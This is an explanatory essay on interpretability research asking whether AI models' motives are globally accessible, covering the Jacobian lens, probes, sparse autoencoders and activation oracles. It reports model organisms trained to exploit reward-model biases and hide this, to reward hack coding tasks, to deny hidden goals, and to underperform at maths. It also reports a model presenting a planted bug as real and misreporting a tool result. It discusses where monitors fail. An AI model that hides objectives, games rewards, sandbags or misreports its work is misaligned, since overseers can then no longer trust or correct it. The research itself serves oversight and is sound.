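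Claude does something similar with arithmetic. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers traced which lens vectors influenced which others. The result of the first addition, 21, was in the J-space but seemed to have been computed elsewhere. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer, while swapping the 21 for 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). So a computation mostly outside the J-space can put its result there for later steps to use. This shows that the arrangement is possible in a real model, although adding 4 and 17 is not an evaluation. The lens might also have missed the 4 and 17 because Claude represents them in some other form, a problem the researchers had already found with small numbers.

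Keeping a goal constantly in the J-space could also interfere with other computation. In another experiment, Claude copied a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and solving a short sum. The fruit and the answer to the sum rarely appeared in the lens at the same token. One was present at only 9% of the positions where the other was, compared with a figure of 29% taken from prompts with only one of these instructions. The answer also reached the top five lens words in 72% of trials, down from 95% when Claude had only the sum to think about. When the researchers asked Claude to think about two concepts instead, the concepts shared positions at nearly the rate expected by chance, so calculation in particular seems to crowd other things out. An agent that had to keep its goal in the J-space throughout a long calculation might calculate less well, and a local evaluation would avoid that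 problem.

The reply works less well for an agent that has to reason about its own evaluations. An agent can't explain to a colleague why it prefers one supplier, or plan for the possibility that retraining will remove that preference, unless its reasoning has access to the preference. A local score that simply strengthens a plan doesn't provide that access. The agent would have to form a second, accessible representation of the preference, perhaps by noticing which plans it tends to choose. This representation could be wrong, just as people can be wrong about why they chose something.

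So the argument from flexibility is fairly convincing for the outcomes an agent plans for, but much less so for the reasons it favours them. Knowing the outcome may be enough for some kinds of oversight. For example, someone who finds "edit the test" in the workspace can step in without knowing why the agent favoured that plan. The reasons matter more when an overseer wants to predict what the agent will do when it has different options.

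### Could a well-practised motive become automatic?

Even the accessible part of a goal might drop out of the J-space with enough practice. The researchers suggest that reinforcement could turn a misaligned behaviour into "a fixed circuit", which would run without engaging the J-space, as line-breaking does. They offer this possibility as a reason not to rely on the J-space alone, but they didn't test it.

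The line-width result gives the idea some support because it shows that complex behaviour can be automatic. To break lines correctly, the model must keep a running count, compare it with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. Also, if a direct route from situation to action earns the same reward as one that goes through an explicit goal, the reward does not favour keeping the longer route.

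The experiments compare tasks that differ in more than practice. Claude has continued Spanish passages far more often than it has named a Spanish author from an unlabelled passage, but continuing a passage also requires no hidden step and no change of topic. Any of these differences could explain why only naming the author depends on the J-space. None of the experiments follows a single behaviour as training repeats it.

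The amount of practice also differs. A language model learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing, with a correction at every token. Reinforcement learning usually rewards whole answers, and a particular misaligned behaviour might appear in only a small share of them. We can't tell from the line-width experiment whether it would take a thousand rewarded examples or a million to make a behaviour automatic.

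The analogy with a practised driver, who changes gear without thinking about it, is less useful as evidence for the conjecture than it seems. In the human experiments described earlier, habits didn't guide choices when people couldn't see the cue. That result doesn't count for much against the conjecture itself, because a language model's input is never hidden in this way.

Researchers could test the conjecture by training a model to favour one supplier whenever a message mentions a budget, and saving copies at regular intervals. In each copy, they would swap the supplier's name for another in the J-space and see whether the recommendation changed. Suppose the swap changed the recommendation 70% of the time in the earliest copy that had the preference and 10% of the time in the last, while the model followed the preference equally often in both. That would be good evidence that further training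 had moved the behaviour out of the J-space. Researchers would also have to check that the model hadn't just started to represent the supplier in a form the lens couldn't read.

They should then try the last copy in unfamiliar settings. If a fixed circuit links budget messages to one supplier, it may do nothing when the same decision comes up in a spreadsheet. A behaviour that became harder to see might therefore also have become narrower. But training can build many narrow circuits, and a model with one for each common situation could appear to pursue a flexible goal until it met a situation none of them covered.

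### Are value neurons too early for the workspace?

The value neurons that Xu and colleagues found in open models might seem to be an example of a motivational signal outside the workspace. The deleted neurons described earlier were in layers 2 to 5 of a 28-layer model, within the first fifth of the network. Xu and colleagues also showed value neurons in layers 2 to 4 of a 48-layer model with 14 billion parameters, within the first tenth. Claude's workspace band begins more than a third of the way through. If Qwen has a similar band, these signals come before it.

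This comparison is only suggestive. The models are different, and independent tests of the lens on a newer Qwen model found bands less distinct than Claude's. Xu and colleagues also report that value neurons appear at various layers across the models they tested, so they may just have chosen early layers for their main examples. The noisy lens readings from Claude's early layers don't prove that those layers hold nothing accessible.

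A signal that starts in an early layer may not stay local, because later layers can read it from the residual stream and convert it into another form. Xu and colleagues found that deleting value neurons in early layers stopped the dopamine neurons in later layers from predicting TD errors, while deleting the same number of random neurons had little effect. This suggests that the later signal depends on something passed on from the early layers, though general damage to the network could produce the same result. Testing whether value information reaches a workspace would require changing a model's value neurons and observing the same model's J-space.

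Removing value neurons and removing the J-space both impaired multi-step reasoning and largely spared some simpler tasks. This might be because value neurons provide input to the workspace, but the similarity could also reflect general damage, the concern raised earlier.

### Agents built with a workspace

Language models were not designed with a workspace, so researchers have to infer where it is before they can remove it. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, avoided this problem by building small agents with a workspace that could be reduced by exact amounts. The workspace has four slots of 16 numbers each, and the part of the agent that chooses actions reads all of them.

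The agents move around a small grid. In one task, an agent briefly sees two cues, a colour and a type of object. It then crosses an empty room and must report each cue when signalled. Phua trained the agents with all four slots and tested them with four, two or none. With no slots, the measures of access collapsed. Phua is inconsistent about the effect of removing only some of the slots, describing a graded decline in the abstract but little change in the introduction.

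The collapse at zero largely followed from the agents' design. Phua wired them to pass information about the cues to the rest of the network only through the workspace, so closing it was bound to block that information. The collapse confirms that the agents used the workspace as designed, but an agent with another route might have managed without it.

The agents also didn't learn from reward. Phua wrote a program that knew the rules and always acted correctly, and trained the agents to copy it. This kept common reinforcement learning problems, such as poor exploration, from affecting the comparison between designs. It also means the agents never had to estimate how much reward a situation would bring, and the workspace held colours and objects rather than anything like a motive.

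Another of Phua's experiments comes closer to a value signal. An agent had to say which of two cues it had seen and then bet on whether it was right. A separate component, called the self-model, read the workspace and supplied the confidence for the bet. Removing the self-model barely changed the agent's accuracy, from 88.5% to 88.2%. But the chance that the agent was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 92% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Removing the workspace while keeping the self-model also reduced this figure to about chance.

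The self-model's estimate of success therefore depended on the workspace, but the agent's choice of answer didn't depend on that estimate. Phua had arranged this too, by letting the part that chose actions bypass the self-model. In another version of the agent, actions do go through the self-model. Neither version shows which design training would produce if the architecture allowed either.

To test whether a well-practised preference still depends on a global workspace, researchers could build an agent that learns from reward and has both a workspace and direct connections that bypass it. They could reward one choice thousands of times in the same setting, reward others only in combinations that kept changing, and then disable the workspace. If the agent still made the repeated choice but failed at the changing ones, practice would have made a learned preference independent of the workspace,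 at least in a small agent. If it failed at both, even a well-practised preference would have needed the workspace.

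## Do trained-in objectives become globally accessible?

Nobody has a complete list of the motives that ordinary training leaves in a language model, so it is hard to know when a detection method has missed one. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model on purpose and check whether a method finds it. They call such a model a model organism. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to two of them, one with a hidden objective and one that learned to cheat at programming.

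### A model trained to please biased graders

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers in place of a human judge. These models can be biased. If one gives extra points to recipes that contain chocolate, an assistant can raise its score by adding chocolate to every recipe.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal this from users. Someone who asked for a banana bread recipe might not find it odd that it included chocolate. Even a careful user who noticed both the chocolate and the bottled water would see no obvious reason for either.

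Marks and colleagues then used the model in an auditing game, which tested whether teams of investigators could discover the objective. Teams with black-box access could only send prompts and read the answers, while teams with white-box access could also examine the model's internals.

The Anthropic researchers later applied the lens to this model at the start of its answers. Some prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?", were unrelated to the biases. Others touched on one of them, like the request for banana bread, and the rest asked the model about itself. The researchers recorded whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words at each layer of the workspace band. Both words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, alongside more ordinary words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". In a baseline model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt. The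 logit lens, which skips the Jacobian correction, showed neither word even in the model with the objective.

These readings identify a topic more clearly than an objective. A model trained to spot biased reward models and refuse to exploit them might produce the same two words. The baseline shows that not every assistant would produce them, but it can't distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that has only learned a lot about it.

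Nanda was very impressed by this result, because the lens produced unexpected words that pointed towards an objective many researchers had originally taken a while to find. But he warned that training a flaw into a model can make it think about the training topic all the time. The neutral prompts give some reason to worry about this, since a model multiplying 17 by 23 has no bias to exploit and doesn't need "reward" to produce the answer. However, the two words appeared most often on prompts where a bias applied, which suggests some connection between the readings and the behaviour.

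The researchers report only lens readings for this model, with no ablation. They could have removed "reward" and "bias" from the J-space and asked for the banana bread recipe again. If the chocolate disappeared, the behaviour would depend on the accessible words. If it stayed, the model might have linked recipes directly to chocolate, and the words would be a by-product of training with no effect on the recipe. The model might also represent the objective in a form the lens can't match to those words.

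### Deception words that came before the reward

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained their model more gradually. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described specific ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning in production coding environments. On a large fraction of tasks, the model learned to reward hack, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had directly trained. After later safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as a coding agent.

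The Anthropic researchers compared four saved versions (checkpoints) of this model on 40 ordinary programming requests. Half asked for a function without mentioning tests, and half showed a test and asked for code that would pass it. The researchers made each answer begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten at that point.

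| Checkpoint | Training so far | Deception words |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Supervised learning, without the documents or reinforcement learning | Almost none |
| After the documents | Texts describing specific ways to cheat | Already substantial |
| After coding practice | The same documents, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More frequent |
| After safety training | All of the above, then training for good behaviour | Less frequent, but still present |

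One prompt was a request for a function that checks credit-card numbers, with no test for the model to cheat on. In the baseline, the lens showed "code", "request" and "prompt". In the other three versions, it mostly showed words like "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately".

The words already appeared in the readings after the model had read the documents but before it had earned any reward for cheating, so reinforcement learning can't have created them. Perhaps the model had only learned to associate programming tasks with deception. A person who has spent a week reading about accounting fraud may think of fraud when they open a spreadsheet, without intending to commit it.

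If that is right, the lens may be reading a learned description of the objective, while the signal that makes the model cheat is somewhere else. The increase after reinforcement learning doesn't show whether the words help cause the cheating. Rewards may have strengthened a disposition that the documents had started, with the words reflecting its strength. Or the model may have cheated so often in training that the description became more relevant to what it was doing, without causing the cheating. Either way, the words would be a useful warning. But they would have to be part of the cause for an overseer to use them to estimate how likely the model was to cheat, or to prevent cheating by removing them.

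None of the four versions learned to cheat from reward alone, without the documents. Training a model that way would help distinguish these explanations. If the same words appeared in its J-space, that would show that rewarded behaviour can produce an accessible description of itself. If they didn't, the documents were probably responsible for much of the J-space reading in the original model.

The signal also depended on where the researchers looked. It was strongest at the "I" they had supplied and weaker when averaged over the first 20 tokens the model generated. They suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity. On prompts unrelated to programming, the lens showed no signal in any version. An overseer who scanned only ordinary conversations would therefore have found nothing, and the safety-trained model would also have behaved well in most of them.

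Nanda found this result less impressive than the one about the hidden objective. He suspects that this kind of broad misalignment has a prominent direction in the model's internal state, which would make it fairly easy to detect by other methods too.

### Removing a disposition that training had installed

The same study contains a stronger causal test, although it involved a disposition the researchers wanted the model to have. Their method, counterfactual reflection training, is based on the idea that if a model thinks with words it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there.

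The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand task prompts, interrupted its work on each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection based on the relevant ones. They then trained the model to write that reflection without being shown the principles. They didn't train it on the actions that would follow.

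In one test, the model received 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model had to write a short progress report and was never asked to reflect. A grader scored the reports from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for explicitly presenting the bug as real.

| Model | Dishonesty score | Score after removing 176 ethics-related words from the J-space |
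|---|---|---|
| Before reflection training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Training caused words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" to appear in the J-space while the model read the transcript. Removing the ethics-related words reversed most of the improvement but did not affect the original model, so general damage is unlikely to explain the reversal. This is good evidence that a trained-in disposition can work through globally accessible states.

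A second test gave a less clear result. The model played professionals, such as a medical consultant, whose instructions contained a deceptive directive. Reflection training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 ethics-related words raised it to 0.23. But removing them also raised the original model's score, to 0.48, so some of the effect was unrelated to the training. The improvement that remained may depend on other accessible words, or on changes the lens can't detect.

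Reflection training works by teaching a model to put principles into words, so the dispositions it produces are perhaps the easiest to find in the J-space. A preference learned from rewarded choices might leave much less that the lens can detect.

### Reporting preferences learned only from choices

Models can sometimes describe their trained-in preferences when asked. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking or avoiding risks, without describing the behaviour itself. The models could then report with significant accuracy whether they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, although nothing in the prompt indicated which.

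Risk-seeking is a broad tendency with a familiar name. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something more precise. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom always made the same kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and +100. The character chose whichever option had the higher total:

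$$\text{value of an option} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$. Take a simpler case with only two attributes, scored from 0 to 1, where Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of +60 and floor area a weight of −30. A condo that scores 0.8 for height and 0.9 for area is worth 48 − 27 = 21. Another that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is worth 30 − 3 = 27, so Macbeth takes the small one with the lower ceiling. Because the weights are random, knowing what people usually want in a home doesn't help anyone guess them.

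Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training text never stated how much weight the characters gave to each attribute. They then had the models choose between new options and inferred from these choices how much weight the models gave to each attribute. These weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

In separate conversations, the models had to imagine making a decision and state only their weights, so they couldn't infer the answer from their choices. Plunkett and colleagues also trained them on accurate reports about some characters and tested them on the others. They then repeated the test with 100 new characters whose preferences they hadn't trained into the models, so the models chose with whatever weights they used by default. The table gives the correlation between the stated weights and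 the weights that guided the choices.

| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, reported by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Natural weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Natural weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

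The original models' reports had almost no relationship to the random weights, so the fine-tuned models must have learned something about those weights from the choices. Their reports were still rough. If both sets of weights followed bell curves centred on zero, a model with a correlation of 0.54 would correctly state whether it liked or disliked an attribute about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.74 would raise this to about 77%. People can be similarly inaccurate. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite from studies of humans is about 0.80.

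For an overseer, the improvement on natural weights may be the most useful result, because it concerns preferences that the researchers hadn't installed. But common sense, which is no help with random weights, could help a model report natural ones. The extra training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for example by giving more negative weights, instead of improving their access to their preferences.

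### Does an accurate report come from the preference?

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on choices might have separately taught a model to choose high ceilings and to describe itself as liking them. Its reports would then be accurate even if they came from a different internal state than the one guiding its choices. Later training might change the state guiding its choices but not the one producing its reports, so the model could keep reporting a preference it no longer had.

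*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) followed up the work of Betley and colleagues by looking for the smallest change that would produce this kind of self-description. A single rank-1 adapter was enough. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a network whose original weights stay fixed. If a layer normally turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, a rank-1 adapter changes the output to

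$$Wx + b\,(a^\top x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors learned in training. The adapter measures the input along one direction, $a$, and adds a matching amount of another direction, $b$. The follow-up study found that a single steering vector could recover the full behavioural effect.

This makes it more plausible that the behaviour and its description share an internal state, since a rank-1 adapter has little capacity to encode them separately. But one direction can affect two independent circuits later in the network. The follow-up study also found that the representations were specific to each domain, so an overseer who found the direction behind a model's reports about one kind of behaviour probably couldn't use it to check reports about another.

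Another experiment, by Binder and colleagues (2024), suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. After fine-tuning for the task, each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. But a model might do this by working out its response internally and then reporting a feature of it, which wouldn't require access to what caused the response.

There is also evidence that models can be wrong about how they reach an answer. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work on addition by the Anthropic group, which found that a model's account of its method bore little resemblance to the method it used. This doesn't contradict the results on preferences, because a model could accurately report that it favours high ceilings without having access to the computation that compares two condos. An accurate report of a preference is therefore weak evidence that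 the signal comparing the options is accessible.

The Jacobian lens might have trouble detecting these preferences even though the models can report them. A preference for high ceilings favours "A" or "B" depending on the options, so its effects could cancel out like those of the value signal in the earlier example. The lens might show "ceiling" without showing whether the model wants a high one. Plunkett and colleagues tested the models only through their answers, so their results don't show whether the lens could detect the preferences.

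### An objection the model didn't voice

Conversely, a state can be accessible but never reach the model's answer. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two possible worlds in cases with no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare versus low food prices. When Claude had a clear preference, the researchers wrote the beginning of its answer, selecting the option it liked less, and let it continue.

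Immediately after the imposed choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. In 88% of cases, Claude then argued for the option it hadn't wanted. In 11%, it stopped after the choice, and in the one remaining case it backed away from the choice but said only that it had no preferences. It never argued for the option it had originally preferred.

"BUT" was much weaker when the researchers imposed the option Claude preferred, so the word wasn't just a sign that Claude was about to give a balanced argument. It was also weaker when they imposed a factual mistake, or a choice that plainly didn't suit some other person, such as a campaigner against high living costs who votes to raise food prices. In those last two cases, Claude almost always corrected itself or stopped, and it defended the wrong answer only 3% of the time. So Claude can reject an answer imposed on it. When the choice is between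 its own preferences, neither option is a mistake, which may be why Claude doesn't reject the imposed one.

An overseer who read only the answers would be wrong about what Claude had preferred. The lens would show that something was wrong, but "BUT" is a reaction to the choice and doesn't identify what Claude wanted or why. The researchers also didn't test whether "BUT" affects anything, since they didn't remove or strengthen it. They showed that a state can be in the J-space with no obvious sign of it in the answer.

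Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness as evidence that people, too, can be wrong about their own decisions. In these experiments, someone secretly switches the options, and people then give reasons for a choice they never made. Claude's arguments look similar from the outside. However, its J-space contained a sign of the conflict, while the people in those experiments often seem not to notice the switch.

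Butlin and colleagues call the "BUT" result striking evidence on whether language models have states that feel good or bad, but doubt that it is enough. The J-space consists of states linked to words, and merely thinking that something is bad doesn't feel bad. Their point also matters for oversight because, if Claude evaluates the imposed choice in some non-verbal form, "BUT" could be a label that the evaluation produces, and the lens could fail to detect the evaluation itself.

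A similar reaction appeared when the researchers told Claude not to think about something while it copied an unrelated sentence. Claude copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden idea usually entered the J-space anyway. "Damn" also appeared there on 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" on 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the idea. The researchers tentatively interpret this as a sign that Claude was monitoring its own thinking. They haven't shown that failing to suppress the idea caused the words to appear, and the instruction alone may have been enough.

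### Were these objectives unusually easy to find?

The model organisms show that some trained-in dispositions leave accessible traces, but they probably overstate how often this happens. Researchers choose an objective before training it into a model, which favours objectives that are easy to describe. "Reward", "bias", "fake" and "fraud" are also common words, so a lens that can only show single tokens can display them. The researchers knew what they had installed, so they knew which words to count. An overseer of an unfamiliar model would have to notice "reward" in a list of 25 words that otherwise described an ordinary assistant.

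Suppose ordinary training produced 100 unwanted dispositions, 30 of which matched a concept with an obvious name. If the lens found 90% of those 30 and 10% of the other 70, it would find 27 + 7 = 34 of the 100. Researchers who tested it only on dispositions with obvious names would report a success rate of 90% rather than 34%.

The training methods may add to the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues used documents that described cheating, and Marks and colleagues gave their model both beliefs about reward models and habits to match. Both models had therefore learned information they could use to describe their objectives. An assistant that learned to flatter people because flattery earned higher scores might never have been trained on a description of that behavior.

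Marks and colleagues also trained their model to hide its objective, which may have kept the objective accessible, as the avoidance experiment with France suggests. A flaw that a model hasn't been trained to hide might therefore be harder to find in the J-space than one it is concealing.

The self-report experiments partly address these worries. The models could to some extent state preferences that their training examples never described, so a disposition can become reportable without a description in training. But the experiments made this easier, because the examples named the attributes, such as ceiling height, and each example followed a fixed preference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an unwanted disposition might affect only a small share of a model's answers, and the reward would depend on many other things. The models in *Self-Interpretability* were also reporting the tastes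 of characters like Macbeth, and an assistant's reports about its own motives might be more accurate or less.

Researchers could measure how much the written descriptions matter by giving two copies of an open model the same random preferences. One copy would learn them only from choices, and the other would also learn from documents describing them. Once both copies chose equally consistently, the researchers would compare their J-spaces and test whether swapping the relevant concepts changed their choices. They could then repeat the comparison with a preference that has no convenient name, such as one for options whose descriptions give the price before the size. If the lens worked well only for the copy trained on descriptions of a nameable preference, overseers could infer little about motives that arise from reward alone from the lens's success with the model organisms.

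## How can overseers detect a signal that stays local?

The Jacobian lens starts from words a model might say, so it is poorly suited to finding a signal that never enters the workspace. Other methods examine the rest of the network or study only the model's behavior. Most can detect a local signal in principle, but each requires the overseer to supply something, such as labelled examples, a question to ask, or an earlier copy of the model.

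### Probes need labels

To train a probe, an overseer collects internal states from cases where the answer is already known, then fits a formula that predicts the answer from the state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the internal state, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. Suppose the state has two numbers and training ends with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The state (1.5, 1) then gives $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, and the state (0, 2) gives $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12.

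A probe can read a purely local signal because its formula doesn't depend on what the model would say. But training will fit the probe to anything that separates the labels. If the plans labelled "promising" also tend to be short, the probe may learn to measure length. A probe also can't show that the model's decision uses the signal, which is why Xu and colleagues deleted their value neurons as well.

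The main obstacle to using probes on motives is that motives are hard to label. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that the model believes are false, which are easier to label. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained such a statement. In most transcripts, an assistant answers a question, a user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. The transcript alone shows whether the reply is false, so the same labels work for any competent model.

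They then used the probes to monitor agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". In one set of environments, the best probe identified the steps after an agent had begun its secret task with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of innocent steps. For the largest Qwen agent, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large model.

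Those agents had read their secret instructions in the prompt. To test trained-in motives more directly, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the model didn't have. Their AUC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and only 0.63 for the last, which had learned to underperform at maths.

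That failure is the most relevant result for local signals, because a lie detector can find a hidden goal only if the model believes it has one. If the signal behind a preference is purely local, the model may deny the preference sincerely, and the probe will correctly find no lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the maths model may not have believed it had the goal in that context. When they showed it an example of its hidden behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93. Another of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to users whom the system prompt marked as enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those users, but only 2% of the same denials when the prompt marked the user as a free customer.

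It isn't clear that any of these signals were local, either. The researchers also measured how much more probability each model gave to the reply admitting a lie than to the reply denying one. This measure had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The information was therefore reaching the models' output probabilities, even though the models had denied lying.

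Probes for misuse are easier to build than probes for a preference that nobody suspects, because developers can write examples of dangerous requests but not of an unsuspected preference. Some misuse probes have reached production systems. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 defence by Cunningham and colleagues against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The defence combines several layers and scores text as it streams.

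### Features that someone has to recognise

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rebuild internal states from a large dictionary of features, each with its own direction, while using only a few of them at a time. A common version minimises

$$\Big\| h - b - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is (never below zero), and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active.

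A motive could be in the dictionary without anyone noticing. For example, a feature might be active whenever the model's plan is going well. The passages that activate it most might be a winning chess position, the last line of a proof, and an email in which a customer agrees to buy. Someone reading these passages could reasonably label the feature "endings" and miss that it tracks how well the plan is going.

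A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may also lack a feature for the motive. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave automated auditors a sparse autoencoder trained on generic text and had them investigate the model from the auditing game described earlier, which exploits biases in reward models. The auditors found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. An overseer using this tool would still have had to guess what connected the habits.

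Finding a feature doesn't show that the model used it. Attribution graphs address this by estimating how much each active feature contributed to one particular output. A simple estimate multiplies the feature's activity by the rate at which the output score changes with it:

$$\text{contribution}_i = f_i \times \frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial f_i}$$

A feature with an activity of 4 and a rate of 0.5 would contribute 2, while a more active feature, with an activity of 6 but a rate of 0.1, would contribute only 0.6.

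Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph of this kind to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. A user asked the model to run code for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which was already active while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

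A graph could trace a local value signal in the same way, because it follows influence through any circuit, not just the workspace. But it explains only one output at a time, using only features the autoencoder has learned. The rates describe the effects of small changes, and a large change might have a different effect. To confirm that a feature mattered, an overseer would still have to rerun the model without it.

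### Descriptions in plain language

Two newer methods put an internal state into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, and add a recorded state $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at each placeholder:

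$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rescaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there. Each oracle trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about system prompts, classified text, or predicted the words around a recorded state. The oracles were then tested on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It could therefore sometimes recover what the models wouldn't say, but it was usually wrong.

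The oracle gives wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the same kind of task and found them correct on 17% to 65% of samples. The confidence they reported when asked was not a useful guide to whether they were right. One oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking 20 times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better, giving the right answer 75% and the wrong one 10%.

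Torrielli and colleagues got the best results by giving the oracle a list of 20 candidate words and scoring each one, which more than doubled accuracy for some oracles. But an overseer who can list the candidates already has a good idea of what to look for. The choice of layer also made a large difference. One oracle named the word 41% of the time from states three quarters of the way through the model, and 6% of the time from states in the middle.

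An oracle might also base its answer on the words surrounding a state instead of the state itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a check that uses identical tokens following different text. If the oracle gives the same answer in both cases, it is probably relying on the tokens.

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. One model, the verbaliser, turns a state $h$ into a short description $z$, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a state. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to minimise

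$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \text{reconstruct}(z)\big\|^2$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the states. The descriptions also contained false claims about the input text "at a substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true.

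These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text. Claims about the model's motivations are harder to test. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions more accurate by adding a reward for claims that a judge could verify, but the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. The extra training might make those claims more accurate too, or it might improve only the claims that the judge could check.

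*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests caution. A stand-in for a monitor scored true descriptions of 40 states against false alternatives. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other states. It scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time against fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims, when guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore identify a state almost perfectly and still be wrong about an important detail.

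Training on reconstruction also does little to make the verbaliser mention a faint signal. Suppose the topic accounts for 20% of the variance in a state and a value signal for 0.1%. Leaving out the value signal would lower reconstruction accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the verbaliser would score better by using its words to describe the topic. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar effect late in training, when descriptions became less informative about two of their test subjects while reconstruction kept improving.

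The best evidence that these descriptions can reveal what a model doesn't report also comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay writer. It did better when it read descriptions of its own internal states than when it read the text, so the states must have held information that the model wasn't using well in its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the gap may be a limitation of smaller models. None of these tasks involved motives, and the experiment doesn't show whether the information was local or the model had little practice in reporting it.

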